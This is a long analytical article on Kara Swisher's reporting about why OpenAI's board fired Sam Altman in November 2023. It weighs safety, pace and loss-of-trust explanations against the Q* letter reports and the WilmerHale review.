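# Kara Swisher's reporting on why OpenAI fired Sam Altman in November 2023

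## The firing and Swisher's first reports, 17 November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. Within five days most of the staff had threatened to quit and Altman had the job back. The board explained very little during that time, so the public relied on reporters with anonymous sources. Kara Swisher, an American journalist who has covered the internet business since 1994, was one of the first.

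On the evening of the firing, Swisher described a quarrel between people who wanted OpenAI to grow quickly and people who wanted it to be more careful. She also passed on complaints about Altman's character. Later that week she rejected the safety explanation, calling it a false dichotomy, and people tend to remember her as the reporter who said that the firing had nothing to do with AI safety.

### The board and its statement

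OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the founders considered an ordinary venture-backed startup but decided against it because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to build. Training large models is expensive, so in 2019 Altman led a restructuring that put a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. Outsiders could invest in the subsidiary for capped returns, but they got no say in who ran it. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by November 2023 and had no seat on the board, as Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit from Silicon Valley's hottest* (2023) noted.

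The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled the whole business, and their duty was to the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match or outdo people at economically valuable work. A dispute over how fast to launch products would be a business disagreement at most companies, but at OpenAI it was hard to separate from a dispute over the mission, which included safety.

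OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three members were from outside the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Futurism, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to remove Altman. Their four votes were a majority of the six-member board, but would not have been if the three directors who left earlier that year had stayed.

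That night Brockman posted a timeline, which SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reprinted. Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening to ask him to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. A little over twenty minutes later, Brockman learned on a separate call that the directors were removing him from the board but wanted him to stay at the company. He quit the same day.

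At about the same time OpenAI (2023) published the board's statement. After a "deliberative review process", the directors wrote, they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered their work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They did not say what he had been less than candid about. They used the word "safety" only in describing the duties of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they made interim chief executive. In the closing sentence, they wrote that despite OpenAI's "dramatic growth" they still had to preserve the principles of its Charter, a short document that commits the company to making AGI safe. SiliconANGLE suggested that this sentence might be a "tell", but outsiders had no way of knowing how this hint about the mission related to the charge about honesty.

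### What "about safety" could mean

Much of the later disagreement over whether the firing was "about safety" comes from people using that phrase for different claims.

Sometimes they mean that the board acted because of a specific safety alarm, meaning a particular dangerous model or discovery. To support that claim, a reporter would need a source who identified the model or discovery, or at least said that there was one.

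One claim is that the directors removed Altman in a dispute over pace, because he was developing or selling AI too fast. That could be true if some directors thought OpenAI was releasing products before anyone understood the risks and Altman disagreed, even if nobody had seen anything frightening in the lab.

Another explanation is loss of trust, meaning that the board no longer believed what Altman told it, whatever the subject. In remarks that Fortune (2024) reported, Toner said all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board, also found a breakdown of trust. Loss of trust matters for AI safety, even though on its face it is not about AI. Directors who have to judge whether a lab is being careful depend heavily on what its chief executive tells them,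 and if they stop believing him in general, they stop believing him about safety too.

Two insiders with the same facts could therefore honestly disagree about whether the firing was about safety. One could say "this was not about safety", meaning that nobody had found a dangerous model. The other could say that it was, meaning that Altman was going too fast or that the board could not rely on his account of the precautions.

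### The posts

Swisher had unusually good contacts. She had reported for The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal and co-founded the technology news site Recode, and by 2023 she was hosting one podcast, On with Kara Swisher, and co-hosting another, Pivot. She had been talking to the people who run technology companies for about three decades, and she knew Altman well. In her 2024 memoir, *Burn Book*, she wrote that she had come to "know and like" him since they met in 2005. Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* quotes that line against her. In March 2024 Altman interviewed her about the book on a San Francisco stage, and City Arts & Lectures later presented the conversation. People on Altman's side had every reason to call her, which is a reason to read her reports with some care but not to dismiss them. Several of her posts on the first night were unflattering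 to him.

Swisher posted on X, formerly Twitter, in short bursts during that Friday. News sites and bloggers copied the posts as they appeared. The copies show the posts' rough order but not their exact times. Where two copies of a passage exist, they match in substance and in nearly all of the wording, including a typing error.

The earliest explanation seems to be Swisher's line that, "As I understand it", there had been a "misalignment" of the "profit versus nonprofit adherents" at OpenAI. She also warned of "more major departures". *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) quoted both remarks. SiliconANGLE also reported the "misalignment", attributed it to Swisher's sources, and added that, according to them, the company's developer day had been an issue. In AI research, "misalignment" usually means that a system's goals differ from those of the people who built it, but here it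 referred to a disagreement among people at OpenAI. The line alone supports little. A disagreement over the company's purpose fits a dispute over pace better than it fits the alternatives, but Swisher had not yet mentioned speed or danger.

She mentioned both in another post, the most important one for the question of safety. She wrote that, according to her sources, the company's profit direction under Altman and a speed of development "which could be seen as too risky" were "at odds" with a nonprofit side "dedicated to more safety and caution". Someone in Altman's camp had called the firing a "coup", and another person had called it the right move. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, copied the post the next day.

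Citing sources, Swisher explicitly described a dispute over pace in which one side wanted safety. She wrote only that the development could look too risky, and she did not say to whom. She mentioned no model or discovery, so the post is not evidence of a specific safety alarm.

Swisher's next reports were mostly about people. Sources told her that Sutskever was "at the center of this", that tensions between him and Altman and Brockman had been growing "over role and influence", and that he "got the board on his side". She also gave developer day a larger part in the story, reporting that the event, and the way Altman had introduced the store there, had been "in inflection moment" of Altman "pushing too far, too fast". The slip, "in" for "an", appears in both SiliconANGLE and a blogger's running digest of the coverage, *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), which suggests that neither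 tidied the wording.

Developer day, or DevDay, was the 6 November conference where Altman announced custom versions of ChatGPT and a store where people could offer them. Platformer described the custom chatbots as a first step toward agents, AI systems that can coordinate more complicated tasks on their own. Agents are a leading worry among AI safety researchers, and the release reportedly infuriated Sutskever. According to VentureBeat, another grievance was that so many users arrived after the event that the research team ran short of server capacity.

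"Too far, too fast" supports a dispute over pace, but it leaves open whether the objection was to danger or to a sales push that left researchers short of computers. The remark about how Altman introduced the store is harder to interpret. It may mean only that the launch was too showy. It could also mean that some directors felt he had surprised them with it, which would suggest a loss of trust, but Swisher did not say so, and the remark is weak evidence for that reading. "Role and influence" describes a rivalry over position and does not itself concern safety.

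Late in the evening, Swisher wrote that the directors who had voted against Altman "felt he was manipulative and headstrong" and that he "wanted to do what he wanted to do". Gruber and SiliconANGLE both quote these words. Of her posts that night, this one comes closest to the board's own statement, and it is the only one that clearly points to a loss of trust. The match is still loose, because a headstrong chief executive may be truthful. "Manipulative" is closer, since a board that feels manipulated has presumably stopped taking what it hears at face value, but Swisher did not report anything specific that Altman had misrepresented, about safety or any other subject.

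According to VentureBeat's paraphrase, she also reported that Sutskever and Toner had sided against Altman and Brockman. Her exact words may have been more qualified. She identified the two sides but not what they disagreed about, so this report by itself supports none of the meanings of "about safety". It also accounts for only two of the four votes. If the board had divided two against two, D'Angelo and McCauley cast the deciding votes, and Swisher's first posts don't specifically explain why either voted that way.

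Swisher did not suggest in these posts that a frightening breakthrough had prompted the firing, though others were already suggesting it on Friday night. VentureBeat described onlookers piecing together a timeline and guessing that recent advances had alarmed Sutskever and others. They relied mainly on a remark Altman had made that week at the APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific governments in San Francisco, that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward".

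### Her own comments and predictions

Swisher often mixed reporting and opinion in the same post, and readers who saw her posts as screenshots or fragments could easily confuse the two. Right after reporting that the directors saw Altman as manipulative and headstrong, she added, "That sounds like a typical SV [Silicon Valley] CEO to me", though she allowed that OpenAI might not be a typical Silicon Valley company. She then said that the directors had a lot of explaining to do, and that she wanted specifics and evidence that they had raised their concerns with Altman and given him a chance to change. If they had not, she wrote, "it looks cloddish."

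The request was fair, since the board had offered no specifics. The remark about a typical chief executive encouraged readers to discount the report they had just read. It implied that if all chief executives are manipulative, manipulation cannot be why Altman lost his job, and there must be another reason. Swisher drew this inference herself and did not attribute it to any source. It is also weak, because the directors of a nonprofit with a safety mission might reasonably ask for more candour than the directors of an ordinary startup.

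Swisher's predictions that weekend were about as accurate as anyone's. She predicted "major departures", and they came quickly. Brockman resigned, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior researchers had left after him. She also bet that Altman would have a new company "up by Monday", but on Monday Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman was instead joining Microsoft to lead a new research team. By Tuesday, Swisher (2023) predicted that he would return to OpenAI as chief executive, which he did.

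### How other outlets read her

Most of the press took the Friday posts as evidence of a rift that involved safety. Citing Swisher and other media reports, Axios attributed the firing to a split among OpenAI's leaders over how its development of the technology squared with its mission of creating safe AI. In Fortune, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) grouped her reporting with that of Bloomberg and The New York Times. A Bloomberg source said that Altman and the board had clashed over the pace of development, how to commercialise products and how to reduce potential harms. Kevin Roose of the Times had heard from current and former employees that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive in starting new products. Lichtenberg and Ivanova added that Swisher's sources were telling her similar things.

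*Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* quotes Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who wrote that Sutskever had likely orchestrated the ousting over concerns about the safety and speed of OpenAI's deployments. Edwards attributed this to "reports" without naming any. Gruber, who had read Swisher's posts, saw a "deep philosophical fissure" between a cautious, genuinely nonprofit camp and one that wanted to move fast and make a lot of money.

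Some of these interpretations went beyond what Swisher had written. SiliconANGLE presented her post about Sutskever as a sign that the Charter's promise of safe AGI was central to the clash, but that post discussed role, influence and the store. Robison was more restrained, linking the "misalignment" to OpenAI's unusual corporate structure without mentioning safety. The first post supported no more than that.

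Other outlets also linked the firing to AI safety. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), citing Bloomberg, gave an account much like Swisher's, suggesting that Sutskever may have persuaded the three outside directors that Altman's accelerated approach was too risky. The Information reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, and that Sutskever had told a staff meeting on Friday that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever's remark is the strongest evidence here because he was one of the four directors who had voted. The rest came largely from unnamed people. In a company of about 700 employees, the same few may well have been talking to several reporters, so the agreement between outlets is weaker confirmation than it looks.

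Even Swisher's critics did not at first accuse her of leaving safety out. Six months after the firing, Disconnect summarized her account as a conflict between AI optimists like Altman and "doomers" like Sutskever, who thought that AGI threatened humanity and that the company was doing too little about it. Disconnect complained that this story of factions had drawn attention away from Altman's conduct. The criticism has some merit, although Swisher had reported the directors' complaint about his conduct on the first night, before dismissing it as normal for Silicon Valley.

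## How Swisher's account changed, and the Q* story, 18 to 30 November 2023

On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the firing was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

Lightcap's memo is evidence against a specific safety alarm, because he is unlikely to have written it if the board had told him about a dangerous model. But he was not a director, and he had worried employees to calm. The memo is weaker evidence against a dispute over pace, since a director can accept a lab's safety practices and still think it launches products too quickly. "Breakdown in communication" is also a gentle way to describe a loss of trust, and it blames neither side.

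Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, became OpenAI's interim chief executive that weekend. In his first statement, posted on X, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". The directors had just hired him and had no obvious reason to mislead him, which makes him a better witness than Lightcap. But they may have explained their reasoning to him only in conversation. Commenters in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*, quoted a news report that Shear had not yet been able to get the board's detailed reasoning in writing. They disagreed over whether this meant that the directors had given him no reason at all or had just not put one in writing.

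The word "specific" leaves some room for a general unease about pace. "Completely different" leaves rather less.

### Swisher's posts from 20 to 22 November

On Monday 20 November Swisher interviewed Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Nadella could not explain the board's motives, since by Swisher's account Microsoft had learned of the firing only about a minute beforehand. Judging by her posts the next day, she concluded from the interview that he did not intend to be surprised again and that Microsoft would probably get seats on the board, "maybe two".

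Swisher began her thread of Tuesday 21 November by reporting that many sources had told her "fruitful negotiations" were under way. She wrote that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, were helping Altman from outside the company. D'Angelo and Shear were representing the board. Sutskever was taking no part because he had signed the employees' letter demanding that the directors, himself included, resign. She added that Shear was "siding against the board" unless it produced evidence, which, if she was right, meant that the board's own negotiator had still not heard its case four days after the firing.

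She then predicted, in what she labelled "my take", that Altman would return as chief executive and that a new, larger board would keep perhaps one of the current directors. She also expected clearer rules for communication between the chief executive and the board, and "stronger safety rules". Altman's return came late that same day. D'Angelo was the one director who stayed, and Taylor, whom Swisher had listed among Altman's helpers, became chairman. (According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, the prior board had considered Taylor for a seat before the firing.) She was wrong about Microsoft, which got a non-voting observer. Her forecast was good, but she made it only hours before the deal, while she was in phone contact with people close to the talks.

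The most relevant remark on safety in this thread is Swisher's opinion that the board had been "a cipher and a little too doomsday focused", and that people should work out how to benefit from the technology while putting guardrails in place against "the obvious dangers". Her complaint that the directors worried too much about catastrophe makes sense only if she still believed those worries had influenced them. She also forecast stronger safety rules, which would be an odd thing to agree on if nobody had been arguing about safety. In the same thread she wrote that the affair was "about money and power for sure".

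Around the same time, she reported, from sources, that some of the key tension had been between Altman and Toner, and that Toner might have come under pressure to leave the board. The New York Times reported on 21 November that Altman had confronted a director over a research paper that discussed OpenAI. Swisher's report about Toner was the most useful thing she published after the first night on why the board acted. She had already passed on the complaint that Altman was manipulative, but without an example. A chief executive trying to remove a director who supervised him would be an example, and it suggests a loss of trust. The dispute may also have concerned safety, since the paper did, but Swisher's sources described a fight between two people.

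On 22 November, with Altman back in his job, Swisher repeated her verdict from the first night. She wrote that he was no different from most talented people in the industry, "aggressive, sometimes imperious and yes, self-serving".

### The "false dichotomy"

Swisher made her best-known comment on the safety explanation to the presenter Chris Wallace on CNN. Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?*, published on 25 November, presented it as a rejection of the idea that people pushing for commercial speed had clashed with people who wanted more guardrails. Swisher said she thought this was "a false dichotomy", and that Altman had been "talking about the problems", at least compared with a lot of tech people.

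She made this argument without citing a source. Altman had publicly warned about the dangers of AI, so it is fair to object when people portray him as indifferent to them. But a chief executive can warn Congress about risks and still release products faster than his directors think wise. Altman's warnings don't show that the dispute over speed in her first-night posts didn't exist, or that it didn't matter to the four directors who voted against him.

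Swisher did not stick to the point either. At the end of November she went through the whole affair with Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor, on his podcast *Stay Tuned*, and told very nearly the same story she had posted on the first night. In the transcript, which CAFE published, she said that the board had shrunk and lost its balance, and that "the P(doom) people" had gained control of it. P(doom) is Silicon Valley shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. She said that Sutskever had become worried and sided with them, and that Toner and McCauley "certainly had a point of view on the dangers of AI". She also said the directors thought OpenAI had become too much of a profit-making engine.

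She also suggested other motives, telling Bharara, "There were other things at play, it wasn't just the doom." She believed that OpenAI had demoted Sutskever a little, and that D'Angelo, who had his own AI company, might have had interests to protect. When Bharara asked what the board had meant by saying that Altman was not candid, she answered, "I have no idea. And we don't to this day." She then guessed that Altman had been trying to remove Toner over the paper and "might've been sneaky" about it. She did not consider this a serious offence, because she thought that sneakiness was normal in boardrooms and that a director who publishes criticism of her own company should resign.

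Between 17 and 22 November, Swisher's reporting moved from the reasons for the firing to the terms of Altman's return. Little, if anything, in it contradicts the first-night post about "safety and caution". Mostly, her opinion of the directors changed. On Friday she had asked them for specifics and accepted that they might have some. By Tuesday she thought they were too preoccupied with doomsday. Disconnect recounts that on CNN she called them "incompetent" and argued that they should resign so that Altman could come back. Lightcap and Shear were the ones who flatly denied that safety was the reason for the firing. People who remember Swisher making those denials may be confusing them with her remark to Wallace.

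### The letter about Q*

The first sourced claim that a particular discovery had frightened the board was published on Wednesday 22 November, the day after Altman's return. In Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two people familiar with the matter described a letter in which several staff researchers had warned the directors of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The story connected the letter with a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star".

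One of the sources said that Q*, given a great deal of computing power, could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at the level of a grade-school pupil. Language models of the time wrote fluently by predicting the next word, and they could answer the same question in different ways. A mathematical problem has one right answer, so researchers took reliable success at it as a sign of reasoning that might later extend to scientific work. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The sources said researchers had also flagged the work of an "AI scientist" team, formed from two earlier groups that had worked on code and mathematics.

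Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who reportedly wrote it did not respond to requests for comment. The sources did not specify which dangers the letter described. They called it one factor in a longer list of grievances, which a later version of the story said included concern about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. Even if the story was accurate, it described a specific safety warning in addition to a dispute over pace.

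Reuters also softened the story over time. An early version, which other news sites republished, called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". Another copy called them "a key development ahead of" the firing, and the fuller text has "key developments before" it. The first headline went further than any of these, saying that a letter had "precipitated" the firing, and the LessWrong thread still has that claim in its title.

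That claim seems to have rested on one person. In the early version, a source said that Mira Murati had told employees on Wednesday that a letter about Q* precipitated the board's actions. In the fuller version, Murati's supposed statement about the cause is gone, and one of the sources said only that OpenAI had acknowledged, in an internal message, a project called Q* and a letter to the board. A company spokesperson replied that Murati's message had alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on whether they were accurate. An employee could easily have read a message about what the press was going to report as confirming it.

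Other outlets then added claims that Reuters had not reported. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* said the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a model that threatened humanity.

### The denials

The first denial appeared the same night in The Verge's *A recent openai breakthrough on the path to agi has caused* (2023), where a person familiar with the matter said the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough. The article also included the spokesperson's statement about Murati.

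Some readers found the denial thin. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* made the better objection, pointing out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought the whole denial seemed to hinge on the spokesperson, who had said only that Murati did not comment on the accuracy of the reports. That statement is compatible with everything in the Reuters story, but the commenter overlooked the anonymous person, who did deny the letter outright.

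On 27 November, after several days of conversations with people close to OpenAI and its board, Platformer reported that the directors had never received a letter about Q*, or any other formal communication about it. It reported that they had also never received a different letter, purportedly from OpenAI staff, which accused Altman and Brockman of deceit and which Elon Musk had shared on X. By 30 November, The Messenger had also reported, in *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), that no letter about Q* had arrived, citing two people familiar with the board's thinking. They added that it was not clear anyone had written one.

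These denials deserve a fair amount of weight, partly because they came from people on the directors' side, who had little to gain by making them. Many people in Silicon Valley were accusing the directors of firing Altman without a good reason, and a frightening discovery would have given them one. The denials are narrow, though, because the board could have learned of Q* without receiving a formal letter, and Sutskever, as chief scientist, hardly needed one to know about OpenAI's own research. The Information, as Platformer noted, had separately reported that Q* made some staff doubt whether the company had proper safeguards for selling such advanced models. It is quite possible that people at OpenAI were worried about Q* and that this had little or nothing to do with the vote.

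Karen Hao's reporting in The Atlantic supports that reading. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions, more or less acknowledging that the researchers had concerns. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to her that it existed and that OpenAI had applied it to math problems, but they doubted that it was a breakthrough that justified existential dread. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and that September OpenAI released o1, a model from this line of work that reasons through a problem at length before it answers.

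When Toner left the board on 29 November, she wrote that the decision to fire Altman had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow down OpenAI's work. If she was being frank, her statement is evidence against the Q* story and against the simplest version of the claim that the firing was a dispute over pace.

There is no documented denial of the Q* story by Swisher, though people have sometimes attributed one to her. The denials on record came from The Verge, Platformer and The Messenger, and from the people who spoke to them. The closest Swisher came was telling Bharara at the end of November that people she relied on thought it "overblown at this point" to claim that AGI had already arrived. She did not mention Q* or a letter, and believing that AGI is some way off is consistent with believing that worried researchers wrote to their board.

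### Who was talking to Swisher

On the first night Swisher had plainly heard from both sides. She described that weekend on stage with Altman in March 2024, according to the City Arts & Lectures transcript. She said "pretty much everybody" was calling her, and she posted what she learned on X and Threads because she had retired from daily reporting and no longer had a news site. She said she was partly trying to rebut false rumours about Altman's personal life, which she had checked and thought were anti-gay.

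People who feared what Altman was doing lobbied her too. One told her that humanity was doomed if she did not help stop him, and she thought this sounded like the plot of *The Terminator*. She found at least some of these people hard to take seriously, which may partly explain the impatience in "a little too doomsday focused".

Altman does not seem to have been one of her main sources. She texted him after the firing, and he replied that he didn't know what to say. On stage, they more or less agreed that he had called her back only once the matter was settled. Neither is a neutral witness, but she could have written her posts without him, because his friends and colleagues knew as much about the talks as he did.

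Swisher explained that she knew the personalities, so she "could guess what was happening" and then follow it up. Good reporters often work this way, and on 21 November she told her readers that she was holding back further details until several sources confirmed them. But the method is less reliable for working out motives than for predicting who will win a negotiation, where the answer arrives within days. A reporter who has watched thirty years of Silicon Valley power struggles will tend to guess that a new dispute is another one, and the people she calls to check will often agree. By March 2024 Swisher had reached that conclusion, telling Altman that it had been "just a power struggle". In the same answer, though, she said that the split between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down was "entirely true in terms of point of view".

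By 21 November Swisher knew more about Altman's side than the board's. She knew who was helping him, how closely Microsoft was following the talks and that smaller investors had no part in them. She had little to add about the directors' reasons beyond the tension with Toner. Her opinions had also moved close to his camp's position. She was recommending on television that every director resign, which Altman's team had at first demanded, according to Platformer. Disconnect concluded that she had served as "a central conduit" for Altman's campaign to control the story. But she could have reached the same view on her own, as more than 700 OpenAI employees did, especially since the directors refused to explain themselves.

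Altman's helpers were trying to influence press coverage. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Chesky had sent a journalist negative information about the board. That report alone does not show where any of Swisher's posts came from. She had publicly named Chesky as one of Altman's helpers while the talks were still going on, so her readers knew he was taking sides.

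## What the WilmerHale review found, December 2023 to March 2024

Before the directors who had fired Altman gave up their seats and he got his job back, they demanded an investigation into why he had been fired, according to Ronan Farrow in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Farrow had spent a year and a half investigating Altman with Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker. The departing directors had told the public almost nothing, and an outside inquiry was their best remaining chance of having their complaints examined. Altman told staff in a message announcing his return, published by OpenAI, that the new board would oversee "an independent review of recent events".

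### Who ran the review

The new board initially consisted of chairman Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. In Altman's message, all three were to oversee the review, but Taylor and Summers did it as a committee of two, so D'Angelo did not supervise an inquiry into his own vote. The committee interviewed several law firms and on 8 December 2023 retained WilmerHale, a large American firm that companies regularly hire for internal investigations. Farrow noted that the firm had investigated Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed in accounting scandals in the early 2000s.

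Altman helped to choose both members of the committee that supervised the inquiry into his firing. Text messages that came out at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported by GeekWire, show him proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft's executives on 21 November. Taylor and Summers seem to have been people both sides could tolerate rather than Altman's friends. He complained about the arrangement ("it's bullshit but i want to save this"), and Taylor and Summers later wrote that the prior board had asked them to serve.

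A more serious problem is that Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the same settlement that had restored Altman. If they had concluded that he should have stayed fired, they would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. Taylor also ran Sierra, a startup whose chatbots relied partly on OpenAI's technology, as O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press.

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives. They looked into management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, and others that the lawyers found themselves. OpenAI has not said what any of these issues were, but the description shows that someone had taken complaints to the directors before they fired Altman.

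On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced the review's outcome in a press release of about 800 words, by Farrow's count. Much of it was about Altman rejoining the board, three new directors arriving, and the company's plans to set up a whistleblower hotline and tighten its conflict-of-interest policy. The findings took up a few paragraphs. Taylor said the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Those directors included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier.

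### A breakdown in trust

WilmerHale's central finding was that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman had "precipitated the events of November 17". The directors had given the same explanation, in vaguer words, that day.

Swisher's report that the directors found Altman "manipulative and headstrong" fits this finding better than anything else she posted on the first night. She had the right kind of complaint, from sources who must have known something of what the directors thought, but she dismissed it as ordinary behaviour for a Silicon Valley chief executive. The review therefore supports her reporting here better than it supports her judgement of what mattered.

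The finding also doesn't establish who caused the breakdown in trust. The word "between" fits whether one person lied or the other was unreasonably suspicious. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the published summary did not explain where the loss of trust came from or how it led to the firing. Taylor caused slight confusion by telling reporters that the breakdown had been between the prior board and "Sam and Greg", although the written finding names only Altman.

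Speaking to reporters that day, Altman apologised for a dispute with a former board member, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He almost certainly meant Toner, which would confirm Swisher's November report that the two had clashed. The published findings do not mention the dispute.

WilmerHale also concluded that the prior board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". Read strictly, this means only that the directors had been honest about their reasons. WilmerHale could have reached the same conclusion even if it thought that Altman had been candid and the directors had misjudged him. OpenAI published no finding on whether he had been candid.

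Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, drew a stronger conclusion in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that since the company had not said the breakdown was all in the board's imagination, Altman's actions must have played some part in it. This is an argument from silence, but a decent one. If WilmerHale had cleared Altman of misleading the board, OpenAI would have had every reason to say so publicly.

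### Safety, security and pace

WilmerHale found that the decision to fire Altman was a consequence of the loss of trust. The firm said the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the speed of development, the company's finances, or anything OpenAI had told its investors, customers or partners.

This contradicts Swisher's main account from the first night, that caution clashed with speed and DevDay brought the conflict to a head. If WilmerHale was right, neither the speed nor the conference led to the vote. The findings fit much better with her later conclusion that the clash between commerce and guardrails was "a false dichotomy", but they include nothing like her argument for it, that Altman talked openly about the risks of AI.

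There is good reason to believe WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development. Before the review began, Toner denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down, in a November post quoted by Fortune (2023). She had no interest in helping the company's later account of events.

Swisher's sources most likely mistook a real and long-running quarrel inside OpenAI for the cause of the firing. The directors had explained their decision to hardly anyone, DevDay had taken place eleven days earlier, and people at the company knew who had been unhappy about it. It is also possible that the sources were partly right. The finding refers to "the prior Board" as a whole, but four people voted, and one of them could have minded the speed of product launches much more than the others did. A director who already thought Altman was moving too fast might also have stopped believing him sooner. WilmerHale's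 finding does not rule out that kind of influence, though it does make pace a poor explanation for the vote as a whole.

The finding also counts against the idea that a specific safety alarm about Q* caused the firing, although Q* was a research project and "product safety", read literally, might not cover it. If WilmerHale had found that a frightening discovery led to the firing, it could hardly have attributed the firing to lost trust instead.

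### What the wording leaves open

The review's published findings do not show that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

A board can distrust what its chief executive says about safety even if it isn't worried about the company's products. Suppose a director asks whether a new model has been through the company's safety checks, is told that it has, and later learns that it hasn't. Even if the director thinks this model is harmless, they can no longer rely on the answer when they ask about the next one, which may not be. A lawyer sorting the reasons for a dismissal would reasonably classify this as a loss of trust rather than a product safety concern.

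The list of rejected reasons covers OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not what Altman told the board. Rejecting that reason too would have contradicted the finding that the directors' public statement was accurate, because that statement was about his communications with them. WilmerHale's findings are therefore compatible with Toner's accusation in May 2024 that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024).

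None of this shows that the directors stopped believing Altman about safety. The published findings do not identify any subject on which they stopped believing him, so finding out requires other evidence.

### The board's conduct

WilmerHale found that the prior board had acted "within its broad discretion" in firing Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut took the second finding to mean that the board should not have fired him, but that is a different claim, because a dismissal can be reasonable without being required.

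Altman's defenders can make a better argument from the phrase "did not mandate removal". Proven lies to a board about important matters would arguably oblige it to remove a chief executive, so WilmerHale presumably found none. But OpenAI did not publish the standard that WilmerHale applied. If the question was whether the law or the company's rules required Altman's removal, the answer could be no even for a chief executive who had repeatedly misled his directors. The finding is therefore compatible with Swisher's opinion that Altman's faults were common in the industry and that he should return, and also with the opinion of the people who fired him.

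WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman an opportunity to address their concerns. This reflects well on Swisher, who had written on the first night that the firing looked "cloddish" if the directors had given Altman no chance to change. WilmerHale reached a similar criticism after three months of work and with far more evidence. Its criticism also seems to conflict with the prior board's claim to have followed a "deliberative review process". Both can be true if the directors deliberated at length among themselves but investigated little. In any case, WilmerHale had vouched only for the accuracy of the "decision and rationales" in the board's statement.

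WilmerHale found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges" and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the directors acted in good faith. This is a kinder judgment than Swisher's, who had called them incompetent on television, but both could be true. The "internal management challenges" may include the rivalry over "role and influence" between Sutskever and Altman that she had reported, but the phrase is too vague to confirm it.

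### No written report

The public knows the findings only from OpenAI's summary, which Taylor and Summers's committee released. WilmerHale did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment that day.

Companies normally keep such findings private. While the review was under way, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* quoted Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, on why directors like to use law firms for this work. Attorney-client privilege protects the problems the lawyers identify, and publicising them is generally not in the company's interest. But the article left open whether WilmerHale would produce a written report at all.

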